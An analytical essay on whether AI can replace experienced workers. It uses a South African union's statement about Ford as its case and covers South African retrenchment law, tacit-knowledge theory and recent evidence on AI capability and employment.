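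To get from one to the other, MISA would have to rule out more ordinary explanations. Ford may have trained its tools badly, as Poon says, or it may have bought the wrong tools or bought them too early. If the training was poor, the tools' failure doesn't show that they can't do the work. Judging that would require results from better-trained tools, which Ford has yet to provide.

The word "cannot" also makes the claim easy to refute and hard to prove. A single company that replaced its experts with AI and lost no quality would refute it. Any number of failed attempts would show only that replacing experts is difficult with the tools those companies had. To prove that no AI could ever do it, MISA would need a reason that applies to every possible tool. MISA hints at such a reason when it mentions tacit knowledge, but it does not develop the idea, and nothing that happened at Ford could settle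 the question.

MISA treats judgment, tacit knowledge and lived experience as one thing, which weakens its argument. Judgment is the ability to decide well when the rules give no clear answer, and lived experience is one way of acquiring it. Perhaps no machine will ever have lived experience as a person does, and if so, that part of the claim is safe. But an employer pays an engineer to find the hose that will melt. If a tool found it just as reliably, the employer would not care that the tool lacked lived experience.

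Even so, the case supports a more modest claim that AI, as Ford used it, did not replace the company's experienced engineers. If a company as large as Ford misjudged its tools, other employers can too, so a union can reasonably ask an employer to show that its AI works before letting experienced people go.

Even if it were true that a tool cannot replace human judgment, that would protect fewer jobs than MISA implies. An employer can still dismiss people whose judgment is irreplaceable, either because it doesn't realize this or because it is willing to accept worse results. A tool that can't replace an expert may also let one expert do the work of three.

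### The price of losing experts

Of MISA's arguments, the Ford case best supports the prudential one. MISA says that the contrast between Ford's American hiring and the 474 South African job cuts, which it concedes were "not directly tied to automation", shows "the risks of sidelining human expertise". This argument requires only that employers underestimate their experts fairly often and lose money when they do, not that AI be incapable of anything.

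Poon came close to saying that this happened at Ford by admitting that the company had neglected its most knowledgeable engineers. But nobody has worked out what the neglect cost. Ford's warranty costs were billions of dollars a year, and an unknown part of that came from faults that a veteran would have caught. Ford is also only one company, and probably an unrepresentative one, because companies that let their experts go and didn't miss them have no reason to announce it.

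MISA's argument gives an employer a reason to keep workers whose absence would be expensive. At Ford, those were engineers with decades of design experience, but most of the jobs the company cut in South Africa were operator positions. Operators can also have valuable know-how, but Ford's trouble with its design tools is not evidence of that. Among MISA's own members, the argument is strong for an experienced mechanic but much weaker for a receptionist whose employer is considering an online booking system.

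The argument can also stop applying once the veterans have trained the tools, as Poon wants them to. An employer who cared only about cost could agree with MISA about the risk of losing experts, keep them until the tools were good enough, and then let them go.

### Dignity, whether or not the AI works

If Ford's tools had caught every design fault from the first day, MISA's factual argument would have lost its example. The prudential argument would have counted against the union's position, since the veterans would have been an unnecessary expense. Keyter's sentence about dignity would be no stronger or weaker, because it concerns what employers owe to workers, which doesn't depend on a machine's accuracy.

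If anything, the moral argument would matter more to a union if the machines worked well. When they work badly, employers have their own reasons to keep people, so the union hardly needs that argument.

By the same logic, Ford's difficulties don't strengthen the moral argument. It needs its own support, and MISA offers very little. Keyter doesn't define the dignity of work. It could mean having a job at all, having some say in how the job changes, or not being treated as a spare part. These definitions lead to different policies. If dignity requires only a say, an employer could respect it and still cut jobs after proper consultation.

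A serious objection is that dignity belongs to people, not to particular jobs, and that some jobs are so dull or dangerous that losing them to a machine would be a relief if something better came along. I find this convincing as a general point, but it depends heavily on whether something better does come along.

In South Africa, something better often doesn't come along. MISA's *Artificial intelligence must not destroy local jobs* reports with approval a speech to trade unionists in which Paul Mashatile, the country's deputy president, raised the shrinking of formal employment. Mashatile also gave dignity a more definite meaning than Keyter does. He said that "No worker must be managed or dismissed by an algorithm alone" and that workers must share in productivity gains. An employer can either follow or break the first rule, which applies even when the algorithm is right. The second assumes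 that AI works, since otherwise there would be no gains to share.

MISA takes a risk by tying its moral argument to Ford's troubles. People who believe workers deserve protection because AI failed at Ford may stop believing it when AI succeeds elsewhere.

### What MISA asks for

Keyter's one real request in the statement is that employers, policymakers and unions introduce AI in a way that gives workers a bigger part in "shaping the future of work". It would be very hard to tell whether anyone had complied. MISA does not ask Ford to take anyone back, and it proposes no clause for a wage agreement, no new law and no limit on what an employer may automate. It mentions only one law, Section 189 of the Labour Relations Act, and only to describe how Ford made its cuts. That section requires an employer to consult before retrenchment, the South African term for dismissal because of the employer's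 needs.

The union can be far more specific about disputes in its own industry. In a statement about Motus, a dealership group, MISA accused the company of abusing Section 189, said 67 former employees had suffered from the process, and contrasted their hardship with the higher earnings Motus was forecasting.

MISA also accepts that AI can assist workers and "enhance efficiency", but it doesn't say where assistance ends and replacement begins. For example, a workshop with four mechanics might buy a diagnostic tool that halves the time each of them spends looking for faults. If one mechanic retired a year later, the owner might see that three could handle the work and not hire a replacement. The workshop would then have one fewer job, even though the tool had only assisted the mechanics. MISA's members will probably face more AI disputes like this than ones in which a camera replaces an inspector.

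Ford itself could endorse most of the statement, since it too says that AI and experienced people work best together.

### MISA's other statements on AI

MISA had made more concrete proposals a few months earlier. The government had published a draft national AI policy, with comments due by 10 June 2026, and MISA said it would argue for retraining funds, worker representation on AI ethics boards and clear guidelines to prevent unfair labor practices. It also wanted AI literacy programs for young people, and cited Germany and Singapore as countries that had invested heavily in reskilling. MISA did not say how large the retraining funds should be or who should pay for them.

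The earlier statement also took a different view of the danger. MISA warned that AI could speed up job losses and called workers' fear of being replaced legitimate. "AI must be a partner to human innovation, not a replacement for it," it wrote. But in July Keyter said that AI "cannot" replace human innovation. The earlier demand and the later claim fit together badly, because there is little point in demanding that AI not do what it cannot do.

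MISA could reconcile them by saying that AI can take people's jobs without matching their abilities. That position is coherent, and quite possibly what the union believes. But it means that "irreplaceable" workers could still lose their jobs, which makes the word much less comforting.

Business Day's May editorial *AI policy needs human oversight* (2026) described a crisis of credibility at the department responsible for the draft policy, following reporting by the news site News24. It discussed the loss of trust when AI systems make something up, and told the minister, Solly Malatsi, to draft a policy with "proof of a human touch". The episode gave MISA a more local example than Ford for its argument that AI needs human judgment, but the South African union did not use it in July.

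Retraining is the most consistent theme in MISA's publications about AI. When Mashatile challenged South Africa's union federations to write a Digital Workers' Charter that included a right to retraining and human oversight of all automated systems, MISA pointed to the study benefits its members already receive. The Citizen's *Mashatile urges reskilling to safeguard jobs from AI; Misa echoes his call* also cited a Google and Ipsos survey in which 70% of South Africans already used AI chatbots and 90% were eager to build AI literacy.

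After the Ford statement, MISA made a submission on the government's plan for the car industry. It asked for a section on the retail trade that would prepare workers for AI, digitalization and new energy vehicles, so that technology improves existing jobs and creates more of them. The request implies that workers' present skills may not be enough, which is a more cautious view than the one MISA drew from Ford.

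## Ford's 474 job cuts in South Africa and the law on retrenchment

In its statement about Ford, MISA set the American hiring beside the 474 jobs that Ford cut in South Africa in 2025. Ford made those cuts because falling European orders had reduced its pickup production, and AI had little to do with them. But a South African employer that wanted to replace people with AI would have to follow the same legal process, and a union could make good use of Ford's experience in the United States at a few points in that process.

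### Which jobs Ford cut, and why

Ford's South African arm announced the cuts on 28 August 2025. It said it was responding to "evolving market demands" but gave no number, according to Engineering News' *Ford SA to slash jobs*. Solidarity, one of the unions that had received Ford's formal notice, put the number at 474. Of these jobs, 391 were operator positions at the Silverton assembly plant in Pretoria, where Ford makes the Ranger pickup. Another 73 were at the Struandale engine plant in Gqeberha, and ten were administrative jobs across the two sites.

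Neale Hill, the president of Ford Motor Company Africa, later gave Reuters more specific reasons, which BusinessTech's *Major carmaker cutting back operations in South Africa* (2025) reported on 2 October. Since April 2025 the United Kingdom had taxed most double-cab pickups as passenger cars instead of commercial vans, and European orders had fallen. The plug-in hybrid Ranger, which Ford builds only at Silverton, was also selling worse than Ford had hoped. It was expensive, and it contained too few European parts to enter Europe duty-free. Ford therefore went from three shifts to two. Hill expected the plant to build about 100,000 vehicles that year, half its capacity.

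The unions' public complaints were mostly about the state of the industry. Willie Venter, Solidarity's deputy general secretary, called the announcement "possibly the beginning of greater job losses" among carmakers, and the union planned to use the consultations to find out why Ford's sales had dropped so sharply. Numsa, the metalworkers' union, also reacted angrily. In the South African Parliament's *Job Cuts Expose Deepening Crisis*, a committee listed Ford's cuts alongside much larger ones, including 4,000 jobs at the steelmaker ArcelorMittal and roughly 900 at the tire maker Goodyear.

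By 2 October Ford had confirmed that it was going ahead with the job cuts. It offered voluntary separation packages, but public reports don't show how many workers accepted them. MISA writes that Ford "retrenched 474 workers". That figure may be too high, because it is the number of jobs in Ford's original notice, and anyone who took a package left by agreement.

### How well MISA's contrast holds up

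The two groups of workers have little in common besides their employer. The Americans are engineers and technical specialists who review designs, while more than four-fifths of the South African jobs were for operators on one assembly line. Ford hired the Americans because its quality tools had performed worse than it expected, and it cut the South African jobs because it had too few orders. Keeping all 474 people would not have increased sales of the Ranger in Britain.

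MISA did not blame automation directly, but one journalist, whose father spent his career at Ford, thinks it played a part. The journalist's analysis in Daily Maverick, *Ford’s retrenchments reflect broader challenges and uncertainty in SA's automotive sector* (2025), names three causes: the R21 billion that Ford invested over five years "in automation and advanced manufacturing", the closure of a local steel supplier, and American tariffs. Ford said the tariffs did not affect it because it exports no vehicles from South Africa to the United States, but the journalist points out that Ford shares suppliers with carmakers that do.

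The R21 billion is weaker evidence than it looks. The same article mentions investments of R15.8 billion in Ford's local operations and supplier tooling and R5.2 billion in electrification, which add up to exactly R21 billion. So the figure probably includes the cost of preparing plants and suppliers for new models, and only some of it went on robots. New machinery may well mean that Ford needs fewer operators per vehicle than in 2020, but it doesn't explain why the cuts came in August 2025, whereas the loss of a whole shift does.

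MISA could still argue that Ford lost know-how along with the operators and will have to train new ones if orders recover. That is plausible, but there is no sign yet that quality has suffered. In August 2026, Bizcommunity's *Ford names Angela Weathers Silverton plant manager* mentioned that Silverton had recently won one of Ford's global awards for plant quality. The award is weak evidence because it is internal and may partly reflect work done before the cuts, but it makes it harder to use Silverton as a warning about losing experts.

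The job cuts Ford announced in Europe in 2023 would have been a better comparison because most of them were in engineering.

### Technology as a lawful reason

South Africa's *Labour Relations Act, 1995* allows an employer to dismiss people for "operational requirements", defined as "requirements based on the economic, technological, structural or similar needs of an employer". Ford's reasons were economic. An employer that replaced inspectors with cameras would cite technological needs, and probably economic ones too, since cameras are supposed to save money.

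The definition makes it hard for a union to argue that replacing people with machines is unlawful in itself. But under section 188 of the Act, the employer must prove that it had a fair reason and followed a fair procedure. If the cameras can't do the inspectors' work, the employer will find it much harder to prove that its reason was fair.

A code of good practice adds detail to the law, and anyone judging whether a dismissal was fair must take it into account. The government replaced the old codes with a single new one on 4 September 2025, a week after Ford announced its cuts, according to the Department of Employment and Labour's *Code of Good Practice* (2025). The law firm DLA Piper's *Recent developments in employment law* (2025) explains that the new code keeps technology as a permitted ground for dismissal and treats dismissal as a last resort.

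The Act has no separate rules for AI, and the most useful recent judgments concern restructuring in general. In *Edge Line Engineering*, a 2026 case about a company that made electrical substations, the Labour Appeal Court accepted that heavy losses gave the employer a genuine commercial reason to restructure. It still found the dismissals unfair because the company could not defend its choice of whom to dismiss, according to the law firm Fasken's *A Good Reason is not Enough* (2026). An employer whose cameras work well could also lose if it cannot justify its choice of whom to dismiss.

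The Labour Court also looked closely at alternatives to dismissal in the case of an employee named Duverge. Bowmans' *South Africa* (2025), a retrenchment guide for employers, reports that the court found the dismissal unfair because the employer had an alternative and should have used it. Making a job redundant did not automatically entitle the employer to dismiss the person who held it.

### Section 189, step by step

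The duty to consult begins when an employer "contemplates" dismissals, so the employer should start consulting before it has decided. It must consult whomever a collective agreement names. Without such an agreement, it must consult a workplace forum (an elected body of employees), if there is one, and any registered union whose members the cuts are likely to affect. If there is no such union, it must consult the employees. A union with no members among those at risk has no right to be consulted unless a collective agreement names it, even if it has expertise in AI.

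The employer must then send a written notice with all the relevant information. The notice has to cover:

- the reasons for the dismissals, and every alternative the employer considered, with its reason for rejecting each one
- how many people it may dismiss, in which jobs and when, and how it proposes to choose them
- the severance pay and other help on offer
- the possibility of re-employing the dismissed workers later
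- the size of the workforce and the number of people the employer has retrenched in the past 12 months

An employer can refuse to disclose information, and the Act protects some confidential information. But if the two sides dispute whether information is relevant, the employer has to prove that it isn't. This rule is one of the more powerful parts of the section for a union facing AI, because the employer usually holds all the test results.

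The Act then requires the employer and the union to consult in a "meaningful joint consensus-seeking process" on how to avoid the dismissals, reduce their number, change their timing and soften their effects. They must also discuss how to select the workers to be dismissed and what severance to pay them. The union can raise anything else connected with the cuts. The employer must consider what the union says and give reasons if it disagrees, in writing if the union made its points in writing.

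In a 2026 case between the finance union SASBO and Access Bank, the Labour Court held that an employer does not fail to consult merely because it rejects the union's counterproposals. Werksmans' *Interviewing for survival* (2026) summarizes this as a duty to seek consensus, but not to achieve it. The union can delay the cuts and make the employer explain them, but it can't veto them.

If the parties agree on how to select people for dismissal, the employer must use that method. Otherwise it must use criteria that are "fair and objective". Access Bank proposed to consider skills, qualifications, experience and the abilities it most needed and, where candidates were equally suitable, to dismiss the most recent recruits first. This last rule, known as "last in, first out", favors the long-serving workers whose knowledge MISA wants employers to value.

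The legal minimum for severance pay is one week's pay for each completed year of service, under a separate law, the Basic Conditions of Employment Act. Unions can negotiate more. According to the law firm Fairbridges' *The Employment Laws Amendment Bill, 2025*, collective agreements and voluntary packages often add to the minimum.

### Extra rules for large cuts

Section 189A adds further requirements when an employer with more than 50 employees plans to dismiss a large number of them. What counts as large depends on the size of the employer:

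| Employees | Smallest number of planned dismissals covered |
|---|---|
| 51 to 200 | 10 |
| 201 to 300 | 20 |
| 301 to 400 | 30 |
| 401 to 500 | 40 |
| More than 500 | 50 |

The employer must add anyone it has retrenched in the previous 12 months to the total, so it can't easily avoid these rules by making several small cuts.

Either the employer or unions representing most of the threatened workers can ask for a facilitator from the Commission for Conciliation, Mediation and Arbitration (CCMA), a public body that helps resolve labor disputes. The employer must then wait 60 days after its original notice before giving anyone notice of dismissal. Without a facilitator, it must wait at least 30 days before taking the dispute to conciliation and then allow time for conciliation, so the total wait is normally also about 60 days.

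Ford's 474 proposed cuts were far above the highest threshold. If Ford sent its notice in late August, it could not normally have started dismissing people until late October. The report that Ford had confirmed the cuts appeared only five weeks after the announcement. Unless the unions had agreed to a shorter timetable, which the Act permits, the report probably describes Ford's decision to proceed rather than dismissals that had already begun.

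Once the waiting period is over, a union can challenge the employer's reasons in the Labour Court or call a strike, but not both. This choice is unusual because South African workers generally can't strike over a dispute that they could take to court. A union may prefer the court if it thinks the employer's reasons are weak, but may do better with a strike if it has strong support in the plant and a doubtful legal case.

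Complaints about procedure follow a faster route. Under section 189A(13), the union can ask the Labour Court to stop the dismissals until the employer has followed a fair procedure, or to reinstate workers in the meantime. It has to apply within 30 days of the notice of dismissal. The Labour Appeal Court described this as a way to approach the Labour Court "expeditiously" in a large retrenchment in *Faeroes Properties (Pty) Ltd v Southern African Clothing and Textile Workers Union* (2025).

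### An invented example: 20 inspectors and some cameras

Suppose a company has one plant with 250 workers, 20 of whom inspect finished parts. Management buys a camera system and proposes to dismiss all 20 inspectors. (The plant and its figures are invented.)

With 250 employees, the threshold is 20, so the proposal only just falls under Section 189A. If management proposed 19 dismissals, Section 189 alone would apply, unless it had retrenched at least one other person in the previous 12 months. The Act counts all of the company's employees, including those at other sites. If the company had another 350 workers elsewhere, the threshold would be 50, and the inspectors would lose the facilitator, the 60 days and the right to strike.

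Management sends its notice on 1 March, and the union asks for a facilitator. Management cannot give any inspector notice of dismissal until the 60 days end on 30 April. An inspector with 12 years' service who earns R3,000 a week would be entitled to at least R36,000 in severance pay.

The union should first ask for the test results, including how many faulty parts the cameras and the inspectors each missed when checking the same parts, and how often the cameras rejected good ones. Management would struggle to show that these figures are irrelevant, since its reason for the dismissals is that cameras can do the job. If management never ran such a test, that would help the union even more.

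It could then propose alternatives. Some inspectors could check the parts that the cameras reject, and others could move to jobs on the line as people leave. The best proposal is probably a six-month trial with cameras and inspectors working side by side before anyone decides about dismissals. Even lawyers who advise employers recommend a gradual approach. Webber Wentzel's *Automation, restructuring and fairness* warns that cutting staff because of "assumptions of immediate, sweeping efficiency gains" is poor risk management. The firm relies partly on the contested MIT study of company AI trials, but its advice makes sense without that study.

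Ford's experience supports holding a trial, since a smaller manufacturer could easily misjudge its tools as Ford did. The union can make this argument in writing, and management must then reply in writing.

Management can fairly answer, however, that Ford's complaints seem to have been mostly about design tools. A union that had relied on MISA's account, in which the cameras failed, would then look careless. The union's better reply is that Ford's cameras alert operators, who then fix the problem, so Ford already uses cameras alongside people, as the union is proposing.

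The American case is most useful to the union on re-employment. Management has to disclose whether it might re-employ the inspectors later, but it can satisfy that duty by writing that it doesn't expect to. The union should therefore ask for a signed agreement that, if the plant needs human inspectors again within two years, it will offer the jobs to the dismissed workers first. Under section 186(2)(c) of the Act, an employer that breaks such an agreement commits an unfair labour practice, and the workers can take it to the CCMA or a bargaining council. The request is easy to justify because Ford rehired some of its former employees, and the agreement requires almost nothing of management if the cameras work.

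Without the agreement, a failure of the cameras a year later would probably come too late to help the inspectors. Whether a dismissal is fair depends mainly on what the employer had reason to believe at the time. Workers also normally have only 30 days under the Act to start a dismissal dispute, but they can ask for more time if they have a good reason.

Ford's decisions in Michigan do not bind South African employers or judges. If management can show that its cameras find more faults than its inspectors do, the union will need a different argument. After 60 days of proper consultation, management may be able to dismiss all 20 fairly.

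### Proposed changes to labor law

On 26 February 2026 the government published proposed amendments to the Labour Relations Act and other employment laws, after more than two years of talks at NEDLAC, the council where government, business and unions negotiate policy. Global Workplace Insider's *Labour Law Amendment Bill published for public comment* (2026) describes the package. The first period for public comment ended on 28 March, and the proposals were still drafts when BusinessTech's *Big changes for work hours, dismissals, and leave in South Africa* (2026) reviewed them in early May. The changes to retrenchment would apply whatever the reason for the job cuts, including new technology.

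The best-known proposed change would double minimum severance pay to two weeks for each year of service. Dismissing experienced workers would become more expensive, but only gradually. According to Webber Wentzel's *A considered analysis of the Labour Law Amendment Bill, 2025*, the higher rate would cover only service after the law takes effect. If it had applied to the last two of the hypothetical inspector's 12 years, the minimum payment would be 14 weeks' pay, or R42,000, compared with R36,000 now.

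Another proposed change could weaken unions in disputes about technology. Unions can currently challenge an unfair procedure through a separate, fast process, which exists so that a court can correct the procedure while people still have their jobs. If a plant refused to hand over its camera tests, for example, the union would much rather get them before the inspectors left than argue about them afterwards. The government wants to abolish this process and let unions take complaints about both procedure and reasons to the Labour Court together, as LexBlog's *Labour Law Amendment Bill published for public comment* explains. This would be simpler, and Polity's *Labour Law Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) presents it as a way to reduce duplication.

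### A national AI policy that has to start again

South Africa has no national AI policy in force. The government published an 86-page draft for comment on 10 April 2026. Just over two weeks later Solly Malatsi, the minister responsible, announced that he was withdrawing it because its reference list contained "various fictitious sources", according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Cabinet approved the withdrawal in early June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reported. The withdrawal took legal effect on 12 June, two days after the deadline for comments, with a notice in the government gazette, the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Withdrawal of the Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026).

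There is currently no draft AI policy to which MISA could add its proposals for retraining funds and worker representation on AI ethics boards. *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline* (van Rooyen, 2026) reported that the new version was due before cabinet by March 2027, with public comment only after that. *SA Officials Fail to Brief Parliament on AI Policy Redraft* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 24 November that officials working on the new version had told Parliament's communications committee they had no mandate to brief members on it. The members were also considering a dedicated AI Act.

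An Act could require employers, for example, to test an AI system before dismissing the people it is meant to replace, but a policy alone would not change Section 189. For now, a union that wants such a test has to ask for it during consultation or negotiate it into a collective agreement.

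## Whether tacit knowledge makes workers irreplaceable

If software could never do skilled work, a union would hardly need to demand test results before an employer replaced people with AI. MISA's statement implies that it never could. The argument behind it seems to be this:

1. Skilled judgment depends on tacit knowledge, which people can't fully put into words.
2. AI can use only codified knowledge, which somebody has written down.
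3. Therefore AI cannot replace skilled judgment.

The first premise is largely true. The second described most software fairly well until the early 2010s, but it describes today's AI poorly. Even so, experienced workers have done well at keeping their jobs so far, and some of what they know is hard to transfer to a machine for reasons the argument leaves out.

### From Polanyi's faces to Autor's jobs

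Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-British chemist turned philosopher, gave the idea its best-known form in his 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell." His main example was that people can recognize a friend's face in a large crowd but usually can't explain how.

Polanyi thought all knowledge had a tacit part, since somebody has to judge when a written rule applies. A specification might require "adequate clearance" between a hose and the exhaust, but an engineer would still have to decide how much is adequate for a particular hose in a particular car.

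He also described a case that MISA's argument overlooks. The police had begun showing witnesses large collections of pictures of noses, mouths and other features. A witness who couldn't describe a face could choose among the pictures to help the police assemble a reasonable likeness. The witness still couldn't say how they matched a picture to a memory, but the police had learned much of what the witness knew through examples.

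The economist David Autor used Polanyi's idea in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (2014) to explain which jobs computers had taken over. A programmer has to tell a computer what to do step by step, so a task is very hard to program if nobody can state its steps. Computers took over much of bookkeeping and repetitive assembly because the steps are clear. Tasks that need flexibility, judgment or common sense were harder to automate, which protected many well-paid professionals and many cleaners and care workers.

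Autor described two ways that machines might eventually take over tasks that rely on tacit knowledge. Engineers can simplify a machine's surroundings so that the task requires less judgment, or they can train the machine on examples, though he found the results of training uneven at the time. Ford's AI vision system uses both approaches. Each phone photographs similar parts as they pass the same point on the line, so the software has much less to interpret than it would in an unfamiliar scene.

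### How software learns what nobody wrote down

Suppose an engineer wants software to spot electrical connectors that a worker has not pushed all the way in. In traditional programming, she would have to define what a bad connector looks like, such as a gap wider than a certain number of millimeters. With machine learning, she collects several thousand photographs that experienced inspectors have sorted into good and bad. The software starts by guessing roughly at random. It compares each guess with the inspectors' answer and slightly adjusts a great many internal values so that the guess would have been closer. After many rounds, it can sort new photographs. Nobody has written a rule, and the inspectors may not know what they were looking for.

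This makes the second premise false as stated. A defender could revise it more carefully to claim that AI can use only knowledge that leaves a trace in data. A bad connector leaves a trace because it shows up in a photograph. A mechanic's sense that a bolt is about to strip leaves no trace unless the wrench has a sensor, nor does a veteran engineer's unease about a drawing if they mention it only in casual conversation.

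The new premise is true, but it no longer supports the conclusion that tacit knowledge makes workers irreplaceable. A company that wants the missing knowledge can add sensors or record its design reviews. This may be expensive, and employees may resist it, but these are much weaker obstacles than being unable to capture the knowledge at all.

The argument also assumes that a machine must use the same knowledge as the person it replaces, which may not be true. Ford has decades of drawings and warranty claims, and a tool that compared the two could learn which designs tend to fail without consulting any veterans. Ford would have to test the tool to find out whether it was better or worse than the veterans, because Polanyi's observation is about what people can explain, not how well other methods work.

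### What Ford's tools were missing

Poon's remarks, which SupplyChainBrain reported, support the conclusion that AI without experts fell short at Ford. But his remedy is to have veterans train the tools, which only makes sense if they can transfer their knowledge to software.

Public accounts don't explain how the veterans' knowledge is being transferred, so it's unclear whether that knowledge is tacit. The veterans may be writing down checks that nobody had recorded before, such as a minimum distance between a certain rubber and a certain heat source. In that case the knowledge was unwritten but not tacit in Polanyi's sense, and Ford could have collected much of it by interviewing engineers before they left. Or the veterans may be transferring tacit knowledge by marking old drawings as sound or risky without giving reasons, much as the witnesses chose among noses.

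There is good evidence that this second kind of transfer can work, though it comes from customer support. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a company that gave its support agents an AI assistant in stages, which let the economists compare agents who had it with those who didn't yet. The assistant had learned from earlier conversations and suggested replies during live chats. Newer and less skilled agents improved the most, while the most experienced gained little. The economists think the assistant passed on the habits of the best agents, who had probably never written them down.

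Customer support is an easy case, however, because nearly everything a good agent does appears in the text of the chat. A drawing contains very little of what an engineer knows about how rubber behaves after eight winters. The assistant also did not directly replace anyone, since the agents still decided what to send. But it narrowed the gap between novices and veterans. Even a tool that cannot do the job alone can make experts easier to replace, because an employer who can get nearly the same work from a novice with an assistant has less reason to pay for a veteran.

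### People, cameras and the two together

Inspection should be the easiest job in which to test whether tacit knowledge makes workers irreplaceable, because someone can remove the part and check whether the inspection result was correct. An ideal study would test people, cameras, and people working with cameras on the same parts, but Ford has not published such a comparison.

*AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (2026) describes a trial in a working factory, where engineers installed a robot arm with a camera on a line that makes kitchen hoods. The system scanned the glass for defects, tested the electrical grounding and checked the motors by sound. Eye-tracking showed that operators looked at the component 82% less often during inspection. The paper presents this as a lighter mental workload, which may well be a relief to operators, but an employer might also take it as a sign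 that the line needs fewer of them. The figure measures effort, not whether the robot caught more faults than people had. The operators' acceptance of the technology still needed attention.

Two studies of software come closer to a direct comparison. *Will AI also replace inspectors?* (2025) compared generative AI with human inspectors at finding usability problems, meaning features that confuse or hinder a program's users. The humans reported more problems, with fewer false alarms and duplicates, but took longer. The study concluded that AI "in its current stage" could not fully replace them. AI has improved a lot since then, so the gap may have narrowed or closed.

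The other study, *Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025), tested how well people found visual defects in video games with an AI assistant, detailed background knowledge or both. Those who had both did best. Knowledge alone did not significantly improve on ordinary manual testing. But when the AI described an image wrongly or misjudged a defect, its users became significantly less accurate, though background knowledge reduced some of that harm.

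If factory inspection works similarly, a plant would benefit from having knowledgeable people work alongside its cameras, because less knowledgeable people are more likely to accept the cameras' mistakes. But the knowledge in this experiment was codified, since the researchers could give it to the testers. The experiment therefore supports training workers at least as much as it supports keeping veterans.

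Even where people and machines perform best together, the number of people can vary greatly. In a hypothetical batch of 10,000 connections, ten are faulty. A camera catches nine of them and wrongly flags 1% of the good connections, or about 100. An operator then checks 109 alerts, nine of them real. A human inspector working alone might check all 10,000 connections and catch eight faults.

The plant could keep only the operator who checks alerts. It would let one fault through per batch, do better than the inspector did, and need about a hundredth of the looking. Or it could keep the inspector as a full second check. If the camera and the inspector tend to miss different faults, both would miss the same one only about once in five batches. The second arrangement is safer and far more expensive. Both count as people and AI working together, so a union that hears an employer promise "collaboration"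 should ask which one it has in mind. (These figures are invented.)

### What the best models can do now

Much of the evidence about AI and judgment is outdated by the time anyone cites it. In one of the more useful recent tests, the research group Epoch AI gave AI models tasks its own employees do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards it applies to people. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model.

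*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% in October 2026. In a second round in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), none of six models met the standard, not even the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hong and colleagues found that the October models did well at clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, but worse when they had to use judgment or pick up a pattern from examples. When Epoch gave Fable 5.1 many examples of its house style and asked for a graphic, the model included far too much information. An Epoch designer given the same assignment produced a clean, simple chart. In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment that gave the models under test too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced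 nothing. It then reported those blanks as an important finding about the models.

These failures look a lot like missing tacit knowledge. Epoch's designer probably couldn't write out complete rules for a clean chart either, and an experienced researcher would have found 22% blank answers suspicious. The graphic also shows that a model can have plenty of examples and still fail to learn what they show. However, Fable 5.1 received its examples with the assignment. Training is more powerful because the company changes the software itself, often with thousands of examples.

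The range of tasks models can do also keeps changing. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

People acquire much of their tacit knowledge by trying something repeatedly and noticing what goes wrong. As recently as July, AI seemed to be weak at learning this way. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described a test in which models repeatedly played a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers, and showed little evidence of learning from experience. The models released in the autumn may do better.

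Ethan Mollick, who writes about using AI at work, argues in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026) that the newest models are almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer. He still finds important gaps, but they are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. His claim does not cover physical work, dealing with other people or most whole jobs.

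None of these tests covers car design. A design review partly fits Mollick's definition because the drawings are on a computer, but some of the reviewers' knowledge comes from handling broken parts. Still, arguing that AI lacks judgment is much harder in December 2026 than it was in 2023, when Ford began adding its specialists.

### Who has lost work so far

If tacit knowledge protects people, experienced workers should be doing better than beginners in jobs that AI can partly do, and in the United States they are. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with, and compared workers of different ages from November 2022, when OpenAI released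 ChatGPT.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups. Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10%.

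The economists also tested the tacit knowledge explanation. They rated each occupation's use of codified knowledge mainly by the formal education required, and its use of tacit knowledge mainly by the work experience and on-the-job training required. Employment of beginners grew more slowly in occupations that relied more on codified knowledge, while employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster in those that relied more on tacit knowledge. Only the second pattern remained after the economists controlled for the share of college graduates in each occupation, so the slower growth for beginners may reflect some other change in the market for graduates.

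This is probably the best evidence available for MISA's view that experience still counts, but it may not show that older workers' knowledge protects them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap among young workers came from employers hiring fewer of them, and that people already in exposed jobs were not leaving or losing those jobs more often. Since most older workers already have jobs, they could have been safe because companies find it easier to leave a post unfilled than to dismiss somebody. The economists acknowledge that a general hiring slowdown would hit young people hardest, but they find a similar gap in occupations that don't require a degree, where people start work earlier.

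Other economists doubt that AI explains the pattern. Iscenko and Millet (2026) called the diagnosis "flawed" when an earlier version of the payroll study reported a 16% decline. A rival explanation is the rise in interest rates that began in March 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. At Iscenko and Millet's suggestion, Brynjolfsson's team compared occupations by their sensitivity to interest rates, and the result hardly changed. But the sensitivity measure relies on pre-2020 data and may not capture office work well. The economists Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounts for a significant part of the link, but this finding is not confirmed by the payroll data.

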